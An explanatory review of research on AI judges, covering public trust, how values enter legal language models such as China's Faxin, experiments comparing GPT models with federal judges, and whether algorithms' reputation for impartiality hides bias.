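Opinion polls suggest that distrust of courts and hope for AI are both common in the United States. *Americans' Verdict*, a Harris Poll press release, reports that 79 per cent of 2,002 people surveyed in spring 2023 thought the courts don't provide equal justice to all. According to The Harris Poll's *Judicial System Sentiment* (2023), 60 per cent hoped AI could counter human error and bias in the courts, and 45 per cent would trust an AI judge to pass sentence.

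These percentages don't show that the first opinion causes the second. When 79 per cent of people hold one opinion and 45 per cent another, at least 24 per cent must hold both, and about 36 per cent would if the two were unrelated. To test for a connection, a pollster would have to compare support for AI judges among people who trust the courts and people who don't.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose that distrust of other people causes a person to shift her reliance to AI, because it seems more neutral or competent. They call this "deferred trust". To test the idea, they asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia to choose whom they would ask for guidance in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

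Students chose an adult most often (35 per cent), followed by AI (28 per cent). They preferred AI mainly for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. In statistical models of three situations where AI was the favourite, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

The support for deferred trust is weak. A common measure of such models is the probability that they rank a randomly chosen student who picked AI above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored between 0.54 and 0.63. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasise a different measure, average precision, on which the models scored at least 0.86, but that measure tends to be high whenever most people make the same choice, as they did here. A separate model, which predicted whether a student belonged to the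 group that chose AI most often, did better on the first measure, at 0.74, but it was also based on only 55 students. Like the Japanese mock jurors, the students were free to ignore the advice.

The opposite is also plausible, because a person who distrusts an institution may distrust whatever technology it uses. In their review of public attitudes, Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. People who trust other people more may also trust AI more. In *Humans vs. AI*, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries and concluded that trust and political attitudes are general drivers of how people see AI, especially in the media.

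The model can include this possibility. Let *s* be the probability that the AI has the same bias as the judge. The tenant now prefers it only if

(1 − *s*)(*ql* − *pg*) > *c*.

With her earlier numbers, the left side is 0.12 × (1 − *s*) and the right side is 0.05, so she switches to the AI if she thinks there is less than about a 58 per cent chance that it shares the judge's bias. In Claudy's second experiment, the description effectively set this chance to zero. For Tai, the Shanghai legal aid client who thought the courts were rigged, the chance would be close to 100 per cent. Distrust of one judge therefore strengthens the case for AI more than distrust of the whole court system does, unless someone outside that system builds and runs the AI.

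National surveys don't yet show which effect is stronger. Kieslich and colleagues found no detectable sign of either in Germany. In Hungary, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people about medicine, hiring, transport and investment, but not about courts. On average, people trusted decisions with human involvement more, except in investment. The size of the difference depended on how well they understood AI, how much they worried about privacy and how open their personality was. NKE's survey *What do Hungarians think about artificial intelligence?* (2025) did cover law. Its respondents recognised a role for machine learning but wanted humans to make the final decision.

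People in Kenya were more accepting of AI in a supporting role. *The rule of law or the rule of robots?* (Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports a vignette experiment on a nationally representative sample there, in which participants saw an AI law clerk's influence on a case as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. A clerk's research may inform the ruling but doesn't decide it, so a person could accept an AI clerk regardless of their opinion of the judge.

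### How an experiment could test corrupt judges

A direct test would combine features of these studies. Researchers would first ask participants how much they trust their local courts. Participants would then read about a dispute before one of four judges: an honest one, one who favours their side, one who favours the other side, or one who takes the largest bribe offered. They would then choose between that judge and an AI. The bribery version matters because only a rich litigant can see a corrupt judge as an opportunity.

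The description of the AI would have to vary too. Some participants would read that independent tests had found it impartial, others would read only that the court had bought it, and a third group would read that officials from the same court had chosen its training data. If support for the AI disappeared in the third group, it would mean that people's distrust of judges extends to the AI. Claudy and colleagues note that trust in an AI may depend on trust in whoever calibrates it, but they didn't test this.

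The type of dispute should also vary. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, by Fujita and Watamura, describes two Japanese studies of whether the content of a case affects the preference for an AI or a human adjudicator. It reports systematic variation that differences between individuals don't explain. A person who would send a rent dispute to an AI to avoid a biased judge might still want a human, even a biased one, to decide who gets custody of her children.

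Researchers would also need to ask people on both sides of the dispute, and to ask the losing side again after the ruling. The tenant's wish to avoid her judge shows that she expects to do better elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether she would accept an AI's order to leave her home, or whether the landlord would accept an order to fix the heating.

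## How values enter an AI judge

The tenant can't tell whether an AI would treat her better than her local judge until she knows what standard it applies. Suppose judges in her country hear 10,000 eviction cases a year and evict 60 per cent of the tenants. Half the cases go to lenient courts that evict 40 per cent, and half to strict courts that evict 80 per cent. An AI then replaces the judges and evicts 70 per cent everywhere.

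On these invented figures, the AI is more consistent, because a tenant's chances no longer depend on which court hears her case. If one ethnic group lives mostly near the strict courts, the gap between that group and everyone else may disappear. But 7,000 tenants now lose their homes instead of 6,000, with 500 fewer evictions in the strict courts' areas and 1,500 more in the lenient courts' areas.

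The 70 per cent figure could result from decisions people made about data or missing evidence without ever thinking about how many tenants should lose.

### From training data to doubtful cases

Mazaraki and Honcharuk (2025), in *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, follow a court's language model from design to daily use and find that bias can enter at every stage. It can enter before training, when somebody defines the task and what counts as a good result. A swift eviction may count as a success for a system meant to clear arrears cases quickly, but would not for one meant to prevent homelessness.

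A model that learns from past judgments picks up judges' habits along with the law. Mazaraki and Honcharuk note that some kinds of case barely appear in the record, and that anonymisation can remove the facts that explain a result but leave clues such as a postcode. If a judge let a tenant stay because she was seriously ill and a clerk then deleted the medical details, the training data would show only that a tenant who owed rent kept her home.

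Developers next reward some answers over others. People may rate the answers, or another model may grade them against a written list of principles, often called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this work with the theory of how judges should decide. Both try to shape decisions in unforeseen cases, using written language that somebody has to interpret. But legislatures and higher courts write a judge's instructions, while companies usually write a model's. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) objects that the choice of principles is often opaque and made without public input.

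Models from different companies can give opposite answers to the same legal question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 answers from five models on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. The models were advising a party, not judging a dispute, and the figures don't show which part of their training caused the difference. Still, a court's choice of model might affect how binding it considers a promise.

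Many legal AI systems also search a database before the model answers. If the search ranks heavily cited or older courts first, that ranking determines which law the model sees. In the tenant's case, ten rulings on unpaid rent might appear before the one on broken heating.

Values also enter through the instructions a court gives the system. One court might tell it to evict after two months' arrears unless the tenant proves serious disrepair. Another might tell it to check for disrepair before ordering any eviction. Both courts could claim to apply the same statute, but the first puts the burden of proof on the tenant.

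Before a court uses the model, someone usually tests it, and whoever writes the answer key decides what counts as correct. Mazaraki and Honcharuk warn that an average accuracy score can hide poor results for particular groups. If disrepair cases make up 5 per cent of a test, a model that gets them all wrong can still score 95 per cent.

An AI judge's values may matter most in doubtful cases. A landlord can usually produce a lease and a payment record, while a tenant may have reported the broken heating by phone and have nothing in writing. A judge could question both. If the AI treats missing evidence as proof that the heating worked, the tenant loses, and 1,000 such cases would raise the eviction rate from 60 to 70 per cent. The rulings may then become training data for the next model, which would learn to treat missing evidence the same way.

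### Faxin, a model with official values

Often no single body makes all these choices. In China, the Supreme People's Court makes or supervises many of them for its own language model, Faxin, which it introduced in November 2024. It has the same name as the court's legal research platform. Sprick, in *AI for China’s Courts*, identifies four databases that supplied its training data:

- China Judgements Online, with almost 160 million court decisions
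- the People's Court Case Database, a collection of selected and edited cases that opened in 2024
- the Faxin research platform
- Legal Answers Net, an internal service that advises court staff on how to apply the law

The selected cases and internal advice record what judges have done, but they also show the model which decisions and interpretations the court's leadership prefers.

A division of the People's Court Press managed the project. Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest developed the model, using technology that Sprick traces to Alibaba's Qwen. Liu Zhiyuan, who works for both developers, said a legal model needs values consistent with the Socialist Core Values, the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal values. Faxin is marketed as having "a correct political orientation".

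National rules impose similar requirements. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions require developers and courts to follow the Socialist Core Values throughout the development and use of judicial AI. A 2024 standard for generative AI lists harm to national unity or stability as a risk, alongside discrimination based on gender, religion, age or health. Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories have built tests for such requirements. One of these tests, FLAMES, checks whether a model's answers respect the law, social norms and Chinese values.

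Sprick says it is unclear how the court tested Faxin itself. The clearest example of what "socialist rule of law" means in a Chinese test comes from LawBench, a general benchmark for legal AI that includes questions from the state judicial examination. One question asks which of four phrases is not part of the socialist rule of law. According to the answer key, the correct choice is "openness and fairness", and the other three phrases, which are part of it, are governing the country by law, enforcing the law for the people, and "serving the bigger picture".

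The question may test exact wording, so it doesn't show that Chinese law rejects fairness. Official doctrine has its own phrase, "fairness and justice", and a candidate who had memorised the list would reject a near match. "Serving the bigger picture" is more revealing, since it means courts should consider wider state goals as well as the dispute in front of them. The Guangxi high court's 2003 order to turn away sensitive wage cases fits that idea.

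LawBench also found that models did well at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing and applying specific articles of law. They may have learned the rules less well than they learned what courts tend to do. No results for Faxin are available.

Sprick regards Faxin as a tool of political control. His evidence shows what values its makers wanted it to have, but he doesn't compare rulings made with and without it, so its effect on litigants remains unknown. Politics may never come up in an ordinary rent dispute. Faxin's official values are at least easier to identify than those of a commercial model whose developer says little about its training, but Chinese litigants had no more say in choosing them.

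### The war-crimes appeal

Faxin's makers stated the values they wanted. With other models, researchers have to infer the values from decisions, for example by giving a model a case that human judges have already decided. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, did this with an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges.

The case was an appeal by a senior officer whom the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had convicted of aiding atrocities by supporting the forces that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

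Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying precedent and the defendant's character. An earlier decision either supported the conviction or favoured overturning it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full text was too long for it to process. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, with rates calculated from the published differences between groups.

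| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Precedent favours overturning, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Precedent favours overturning, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges upheld the conviction more often when they disliked the defendant, and they showed no sign of following precedent. Precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not, which made the model more like the law students in a later version of the experiment.

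The table also shows two reasons for caution. First, nearly all of the judges' sympathy effect comes from the first row, and each row covers only about eight judges on average. Second, GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than the summary suggests. It upheld the conviction about three times in four even when precedent favoured overturning it. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, since appeal courts usually affirm. If so, GPT-4o had a default for doubtful cases that nobody had deliberately set.

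Posner and Saran changed the instructions to try to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Telling it to consider sympathy didn't make it respond to sympathy, but precedent stopped affecting its decisions. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who looks beyond formal rules to moral and practical consequences, it reached the same decision but defended it with policy arguments. When they asked it to review the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of an appeal judge, it disagreed with the conviction much more often in the versions where precedent favoured overturning it. A court therefore can't assume that its instructions to an AI judge will have the intended effect.

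GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with different settings and newer models. In 12 of 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models responded to sympathy, but not consistently, and one was harsher towards the sympathetic defendant.

### Why formalists and realists disagree

Formalists believe that judges should apply statutes and precedents even when they dislike the result. In their view, GPT-4o did better than the judges because it ignored a fact that should not have mattered. They worry that judges who depart from the law take over the legislature's job. Posner and Saran give the example of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear. Many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety, which undermined the statute.

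Kieffaber (2026) extends the formalist argument in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a new nation that could have an AI decide its cases, and argues that anyone who calls this a dystopia cannot be a textualist. Textualists interpret a statute by the meaning of its words. In his view, the ultimate justification for textualism is predictability, and an AI would be far more predictable than any existing court.

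Realists reply that no legislature can foresee every case. A judge who bends a rule may prevent a result that the public would find absurd or cruel, and over time this helps the law develop. Posner and Saran lean towards this view, mainly because GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that if following precedent more closely made GPT-4o a better judge, the students would also have been better judges than the professionals, which they find hard to believe.

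That argument is weaker than they suggest. Professional judges may be better than students at most of the job but worse at ignoring a defendant's character. Experience might also make them more confident about disregarding a precedent they should follow. Sympathy for the officer is a poor example of realist wisdom, because his later work for reconciliation doesn't change what he did during the war. A judge who frees him for being likeable shows a similar bias to one who favours landlords.

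But the judges may have had better reasons that the experiment didn't measure. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject them.

### Newer models and the damages cap

A later experiment gives the realists a better example. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car-accident case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 US federal judges. A badly injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law, as the experiment presented it, capped recovery for such harm at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge had to choose which state's law applied.

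In half of the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it was in South Dakota, which has a more flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic.

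On Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law, GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5 or the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, while older models ranged from 50 to 92 per cent.

The judges applied the cap less often than they should have, in 31 per cent of their cases instead of the correct 46 per cent. Posner and Saran think many of them considered it unjust to deny a seriously injured person full compensation. That objection differs from sympathy for one litigant, because a judge who thinks caps unjust would want to compensate an unpleasant victim too. Other judges have openly reached similar conclusions, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

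GPT-5's perfect score also depends on who decided which answers were correct. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections and even consider which state has the better law. When the driver and passenger both lived in Kansas, only 18 per cent of the judges applied the cap if the passenger was sympathetic, and 33 per cent if the driver was. GPT-5 applied it every time. If the law leaves the question open, GPT-5 was replacing the judges' disagreement with a single answer rather than correcting their errors.

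GPT-4.1, an older model, shows how consistency can hide a plain mistake. It applied the law of the parties' home state every time. By the experimenters' reading, that was right in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming, where the law of the accident's location applies, so the model got half of the cases wrong even though it treated all litigants alike.

### When 1,000 more evictions are a mistake

The same questions apply when judging whether the AI that evicts 70 per cent of tenants is misaligned. We first need to know how many of the 10,000 tenants the law required the court to evict. The judges' average of 60 per cent is not a legal standard, so departing from it does not show that the AI is misaligned.

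Call the number of tenants whom a court wrongly evicts *W*, and the number of landlords whose valid claims it wrongly refuses *R*. Then

*W* − *R* = evictions ordered − evictions the law requires.

An AI judge's eviction rate shows only the difference between the number of wrongful evictions and the number of wrongful refusals to evict. The AI could evict the right number of tenants but choose the wrong ones, because equal numbers of the two errors cancel out in the rate.

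The next table shows the fewest errors each system could make, given its eviction rates, if the strict and lenient courts hear similar cases and the law therefore requires the same eviction rate in both.

| Evictions the law requires | Judges: wrongful evictions | Judges: wrongful refusals | AI: wrongful evictions | AI: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
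| 70% | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

If the law requires 70 per cent, the AI may be correcting the courts' mistakes. The 1,000 additional evictions would then be ones that landlords were owed and lenient courts had refused, while some tenants in strict courts would keep homes they would otherwise have lost unlawfully. For example, the lenient judges might have been giving tenants extra months to pay without the legal power to do so.

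If the law requires only 50 per cent, the AI is misaligned. It makes at least as many errors as the judges' minimum, and on balance those errors hurt tenants. It probably fails to apply a rule or reverses the burden of proof, for example by treating unrecorded repair requests as if they never happened.

In the middle row, the judges' average is exactly right, and the AI evicts 1,000 more tenants than the law requires. But on these minimum figures, the AI wrongly evicts no more tenants than the judges did, and it doesn't refuse valid claims. The AI could be better than the judges and still be misaligned, because its errors favour landlords. A court should fix that bias, but going back to the old judges might be worse.

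Some statutes don't determine how often judges should rule a given way. If the law allows eviction only where it is "reasonable", a judge who orders it in 40 per cent of cases and one who orders it in 80 per cent may both be acting within their powers. An AI used nationwide that orders eviction in 70 per cent of cases is setting housing policy. Equal treatment could be a good reason to have such a policy, but it isn't a reason to choose 70 per cent over 50.

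Lenient judges may also have been softening a statute that most citizens find too harsh, as some judges apparently did with the damages cap. An AI that applied the statute exactly would end that practice. Formalists would welcome this because voters could see what the statute does and ask the legislature to change it, but realists would point out that tenants would lose their homes in the meantime.

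### Specifying and checking an AI judge's values

In *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) treat these problems as questions of value alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend. They ask how a court could make an advanced AI judge follow whatever values it ought to have, without arguing for particular values such as fairness. They borrow two ideas from AI safety research.

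Specification means stating the system's goals correctly. "Decide as past judges did" would be a poor specification for evictions, because the strict and lenient judges contradicted one another. "Apply the statute" is better, but it doesn't settle who must prove disrepair or what "reasonable" means. Assurance covers the ways people monitor a system and keep control of it once it is in use. Even a court that has written the right rule may still need to check whether the AI follows it, as GPT-4o's responses to changed instructions suggest.

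This approach is useful because it distinguishes a badly chosen rule from a good rule that the system doesn't follow. But it can't determine which values are right. A formalist and a realist could both accept everything Winter and colleagues say about specification and still write opposite specifications.

Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, sees a democratic advantage in having to write an AI judge's values down. His example is a bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues trained on data about 758,027 defendants in New York City. Their simulations suggested that it could cut crime, counting missed court dates and new arrests, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Legislators could choose openly between these options, whereas the trade-off human judges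 make is the unplanned result of thousands of separate decisions.

Evictions would be harder to treat this way. A bail algorithm predicts something researchers can later observe, such as whether a defendant came to court, but no later event shows whether evicting a tenant was reasonable. Legislators could still decide openly who has to prove disrepair, or how long a tenant should get to repay arrears.

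Winter worries more that advanced AI would shift power away from judges and threaten their independence. Today, a government that wanted more evictions would have to persuade or replace many judges, some of whom would resist. With a single AI system, it might only have to change the instructions.

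## Does a reputation for impartiality hide bias?

A government that changed the instructions of a national AI judge would have less to fear from the public if people assumed that a machine treats everybody alike. The argument that such a reputation protects a biased system has four steps, and researchers can test each of them:

1. People believe that a machine ignores who it is judging.
2. They therefore think that those who do badly before it deserve to.
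3. They object less than they would if a human had made the same decisions.
4. Because fewer people object, the bias lasts longer.

Suppose an AI judge evicts 70 per cent of the tenants from one ethnic group and 50 per cent of everyone else. Someone who trusts the machine to ignore ethnicity may conclude that people in that group pay their rent less reliably. If a human judge had produced the same figures, the same person might have suspected prejudice.

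### Disparities that people don't see as bias

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) provide the most direct support for this argument in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* They found that people were less likely to see decisions that produced gender or racial disparities as biased when an algorithm made them than when a human did. People believed that algorithms, unlike humans, apply the same rules to everyone regardless of individual characteristics.

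This belief can also count against an algorithm. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, cite research in which people resisted automated decisions that might overlook what was unique about them. An algorithm's indifference to the individual seems to reassure people when they fear discrimination and put them off when they want someone to consider their circumstances, and a tenant might have both reactions to the same AI judge.

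In Bonezzi and Ostinelli's research, the perception led people to endorse stereotypes that fuel discrimination and made them less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. Members of stigmatised groups shared the perception, which is worrying for a court because these people are the most likely to have grounds for an appeal.

### Weaker outrage at discrimination in hiring

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants in all. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues expected people to be less angry at a discriminating algorithm because people would not think it had a prejudiced motive.

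All eight experiments were about hiring. They drew on the case of a recruitment tool that Amazon built and later scrapped, which had penalised applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In a typical version, a technology company hires almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist systematically gives female applicants lower ratings. Participants therefore knew that women had been treated worse, and only the source of that treatment varied.

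The table gives average scores from the seven experiments that compared an algorithm with a human. Scores run from 0 to 100 unless otherwise noted.

| What participants rated | Participants analysed | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive | 230, US | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770, US | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company | 458, US | 64.5 | 60.2 (difference not significant) |
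| Negative view of the company | 211, US (about half read about discrimination) | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Outrage, from 1 to 7 | 155 technology workers, Norway | 6.16 | 6.60 |
| Outrage, from 1 to 7 | 783, US and Canada (in four groups) | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225 men, US and Canada | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The algorithm's reputation softened people's reaction, but they were still angry at it and still recognised the discrimination. In the first experiment, they rated its conduct 80 out of 100 for being discriminatory, compared with 89 for the specialist's.

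The effect on outrage is probably real but small. In two of the experiments, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more people after registering their plan to do so. The results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Five further studies found the same pattern, with effects ranging from a Cohen's *d* of 0.80 among 122 people to 0.26 in a British sample of 1,503. The lower figure is the safer estimate because it comes from the largest sample.

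Perceived motive seems to explain much of the difference, since people find it harder to suspect a program of bad faith than to suspect a judge. In the experiment with 770 people, the gap in outrage disappeared once Bigman and colleagues controlled for how prejudiced each participant thought the decision-maker was. This fits Tyler's finding that Chicago residents judged a procedure largely by whether the official seemed to be trying to be fair.

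People can still suspect an algorithm's makers. In one experiment, some participants were told that the algorithm came from a company known for its hostility to women, and others that it came from a company that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally. Although the discrimination was identical, outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 in the first case, about the same as for a human, and 4.96 in the second. A court could therefore reduce anger at a biased system by publicising the good character of the people who built it.

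But motive doesn't explain everything. When Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm as having humanlike tastes and opinions, participants thought it was more prejudiced but were no more outraged.

The Norwegian experiment tested whether the effect comes from ignorance about AI. Its participants worked at five companies that supply technology to banks, and they imagined that the discrimination had happened at their own employer. They rated their own knowledge of AI against that of the average Norwegian. Those whose ratings were well below the sample's average showed no difference in outrage between the algorithm and the human. The gap appeared among people with average ratings and was widest among those with the highest. Teaching the public about AI might therefore not make people angrier when it discriminates, and might even make them less angry.

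Less anger did not clearly lead to weaker demands. The Norwegian workers showed no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, although a sample of 155 could easily miss a small difference. Before participants learned of any discrimination, they were already more outraged at the company itself if it used an algorithm than if it used a specialist (23.6 against 11.4). The discrimination then added about 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the specialist, which left outrage at the two companies roughly equal.

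Participants held the company less legally liable when an algorithm was responsible. But in the story they read, liability required intentional prejudice, so some may have been applying the rule correctly. Bigman and colleagues don't claim that weaker outrage is irrational, and they note that an algorithm's bias may be easier to correct than a person's.

These experiments don't support the idea that people see the unequal outcome as deserved. In one, participants rated how far they agreed that men are statistically better at maths than women. Average agreement was about 20 out of 100, whether an algorithm or a human had marked the women down. This differs from Bonezzi and Ostinelli's result on stereotypes, but it comes from only one question, and the story left little room for an innocent explanation.

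### Experiments in which people judged the algorithm more harshly

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that bias damaged an algorithm's reputation more than a human's. They showed 179 Americans forecasts of whether ten loan applicants would repay. Some participants thought a credit analyst had made the forecasts, and others thought a statistical model had. After each forecast, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

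Everybody saw four mistakes, each a prediction that a reliable borrower would default. In one version, the mistakes affected men and women equally. In the other, they affected all four women who had repaid and none of the men.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (*d* = 0.33) and were less willing to have their own bank use it (*d* = 0.53). The model and the analyst had similar ratings until the first mistake. That mistake lowered both sets of ratings by similar amounts when the mistakes were unbiased, but when they were biased, the model's fairness rating fell further than the analyst's (*d* = 0.43).

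The written comments showed the same difference. Eight of the 34 classifiable comments on the model mentioned unfairness, compared with four of the 44 on the analyst. Two people who had seen the analyst reject every woman praised the analyst as fair. Each version had only about 45 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

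Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied people from groups that the algorithm had disadvantaged. They argue that such people object more when an algorithm seems to sort people by social category, as a prejudiced human would. Three of their experiments varied the explanation for the bias:

- In a story about a hospital's face recognition, 366 African Americans were less willing to recommend the hospital when unrepresentative training data had caused the discrimination (3.24 out of 7) than when they read no such explanation (4.04).
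- In a story about car insurance, 380 African Americans thought worse of an insurer whose algorithm used proxies, meaning characteristics that stand in for race, as a postcode can (1.81 against 2.34).
- In a story about online courses, 422 women thought better of a university whose algorithm had disadvantaged women by a statistical rule based on historical facts (4.66 against 4.11).

On balance, the university result supports the argument about hidden bias. When the unequal treatment seemed to come from objective data, women who read about discrimination against women judged the university no more harshly than women who read about a preference for women. A court could truthfully describe most AI judges in similar terms, as systems that have learned from thousands of past cases.

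Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also analysed 2,244 complaints about algorithms and other automated systems that older Americans had sent to a consumer finance regulator. Complaints that mentioned bias or unfairness had a more negative tone, but this is weak evidence because a word such as "unfair" may itself make a complaint count as more negative. Neither the complaints nor the experiments included a human decision-maker for comparison, so they show which algorithms annoy people most but not whether people would have been angrier at a human.

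How fair people think an algorithm is also depends on whom it disadvantages. Kim and colleagues asked 604 Americans to imagine that they and a friend of another race had used the same automated service, such as a loan website or a passport gate, and that it had treated one of them worse. People of colour thought the algorithm less fair when it had disadvantaged them than when it had disadvantaged their friend, while white participants thought it less fair when it had disadvantaged their friend. This counts against the idea that people from minorities generally accept an algorithm's unequal results as neutral, although this study did not compare the algorithm with a human decision-maker either.

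*People see more of their biases in algorithms* reports an experiment in which people found more bias in decisions they attributed to an algorithm than in those they attributed to themselves, and were more likely to correct the algorithm's. The Conversation's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (2024) adds that these corrections made the ratings less biased. But people are often lenient with themselves, and litigants don't judge their own cases, so the result may not apply when the alternative to an algorithm is another person.

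### Blame when a judge follows an algorithm

Only one of these studies is about a court. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the fear that judges can escape blame by following an algorithm. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

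In two samples totalling 2,765 people, participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale. The increase was about 6 per cent for a judge who had rejected its advice to imprison the driver. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. Advice from an algorithm had much the same effect as advice from the probation officer.

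A third sample of 1,423 people showed no significant difference in blame between a judge who had used the algorithm and one who hadn't. Some participants apparently thought that a judge who follows an algorithm has failed to do the job, and one commented that judges "hold the office".

Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a decision that turns out badly if they followed the recommendation. If so, a biased recommendation could influence rulings, since judges may not know that the public would still hold them responsible.

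The experiment tests only part of the argument about hidden bias. It involves a single decision that ends in a death, so it is obvious that something went wrong. It includes no disparity between groups, and a human judge makes the ruling in every version. The results are more reassuring about AI that advises judges than about AI that replaces them.

### What could reconcile the findings

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Bigman and colleagues mostly asked about outrage, which depends on motive, while Mok and colleagues asked about fairness and trust. Someone can think a faulty parking meter is unfair and want the council to remove it without being as angry as they would be at a dishonest traffic warden. Both results could therefore hold for the same AI judge.

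A reputation for impartiality may also last only until people see clear evidence against it. Mok's participants quickly learned whether each forecast was right, and they turned against the model only after it had made a mistake. In Bonezzi and Ostinelli's research, people had to judge for themselves whether a disparity indicated bias. Court cases are usually more like this, because no later event reveals whether an eviction was right. A person's expectations and reactions can also differ. In Chugunova and Luhan's study, most participants chose an algorithm, but people were less satisfied with its decisions.

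Whether people notice bias also depends on what comparisons they can make. Kim's participants knew that a similar friend of another race had done better. A tenant who loses before an AI judge knows her own result and perhaps a neighbour's, so she may have no way to tell if the system treats her group badly.

A reputation for impartiality may be most likely to hide bias when outcomes are ambiguous, the explanation sounds statistical, and the people affected can't compare their cases. This is a hypothesis, because no single experiment has varied all three conditions.

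The evidence also comes from different settings, and the steps of the argument are not equally well supported:

| Step | Main evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| People believe that machines ignore who they are judging | Bonezzi and Ostinelli; also Claudy and colleagues, whose participants rated an AI as more impartial than a manager | Decisions with gender or racial disparities; hiring |
| People see unequal outcomes as deserved | Mixed: Bonezzi and Ostinelli found more stereotyping, Bigman and colleagues did not | Decisions with gender or racial disparities; hiring |
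| People object less | Less outrage in Bigman and colleagues; harsher ratings in Mok and colleagues; no shift of blame in Ozer and colleagues | Hiring; loans; a judge who receives advice |
| Bias lasts longer | None of these studies followed a biased system over time | None |

The link between perceived motive and weaker outrage is the best-tested part of the argument, but all the evidence for it comes from hiring. Bigman and colleagues suspect that it also holds for sentencing and parole, but courts differ from employers in ways that could matter. Judges have to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Many people also already distrust algorithms in criminal justice. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey cited by Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 61 per cent of Black and 49 per cent of white Americans considered them unfair.

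### Bias that treats everyone alike

Except for the study of blame, these experiments concern disparities between groups, such as women and men or Black and white customers. But an AI judge can be misaligned without producing such a disparity. For example, the system that evicts 70 per cent of tenants everywhere would be misaligned if the law required fewer evictions.

People would then be right to believe that the machine ignores who it is judging. Their mistake would be to infer that people who lose before an impartial judge deserve to lose. An audit that compared groups would confirm that the system is impartial and might make that inference more convincing.

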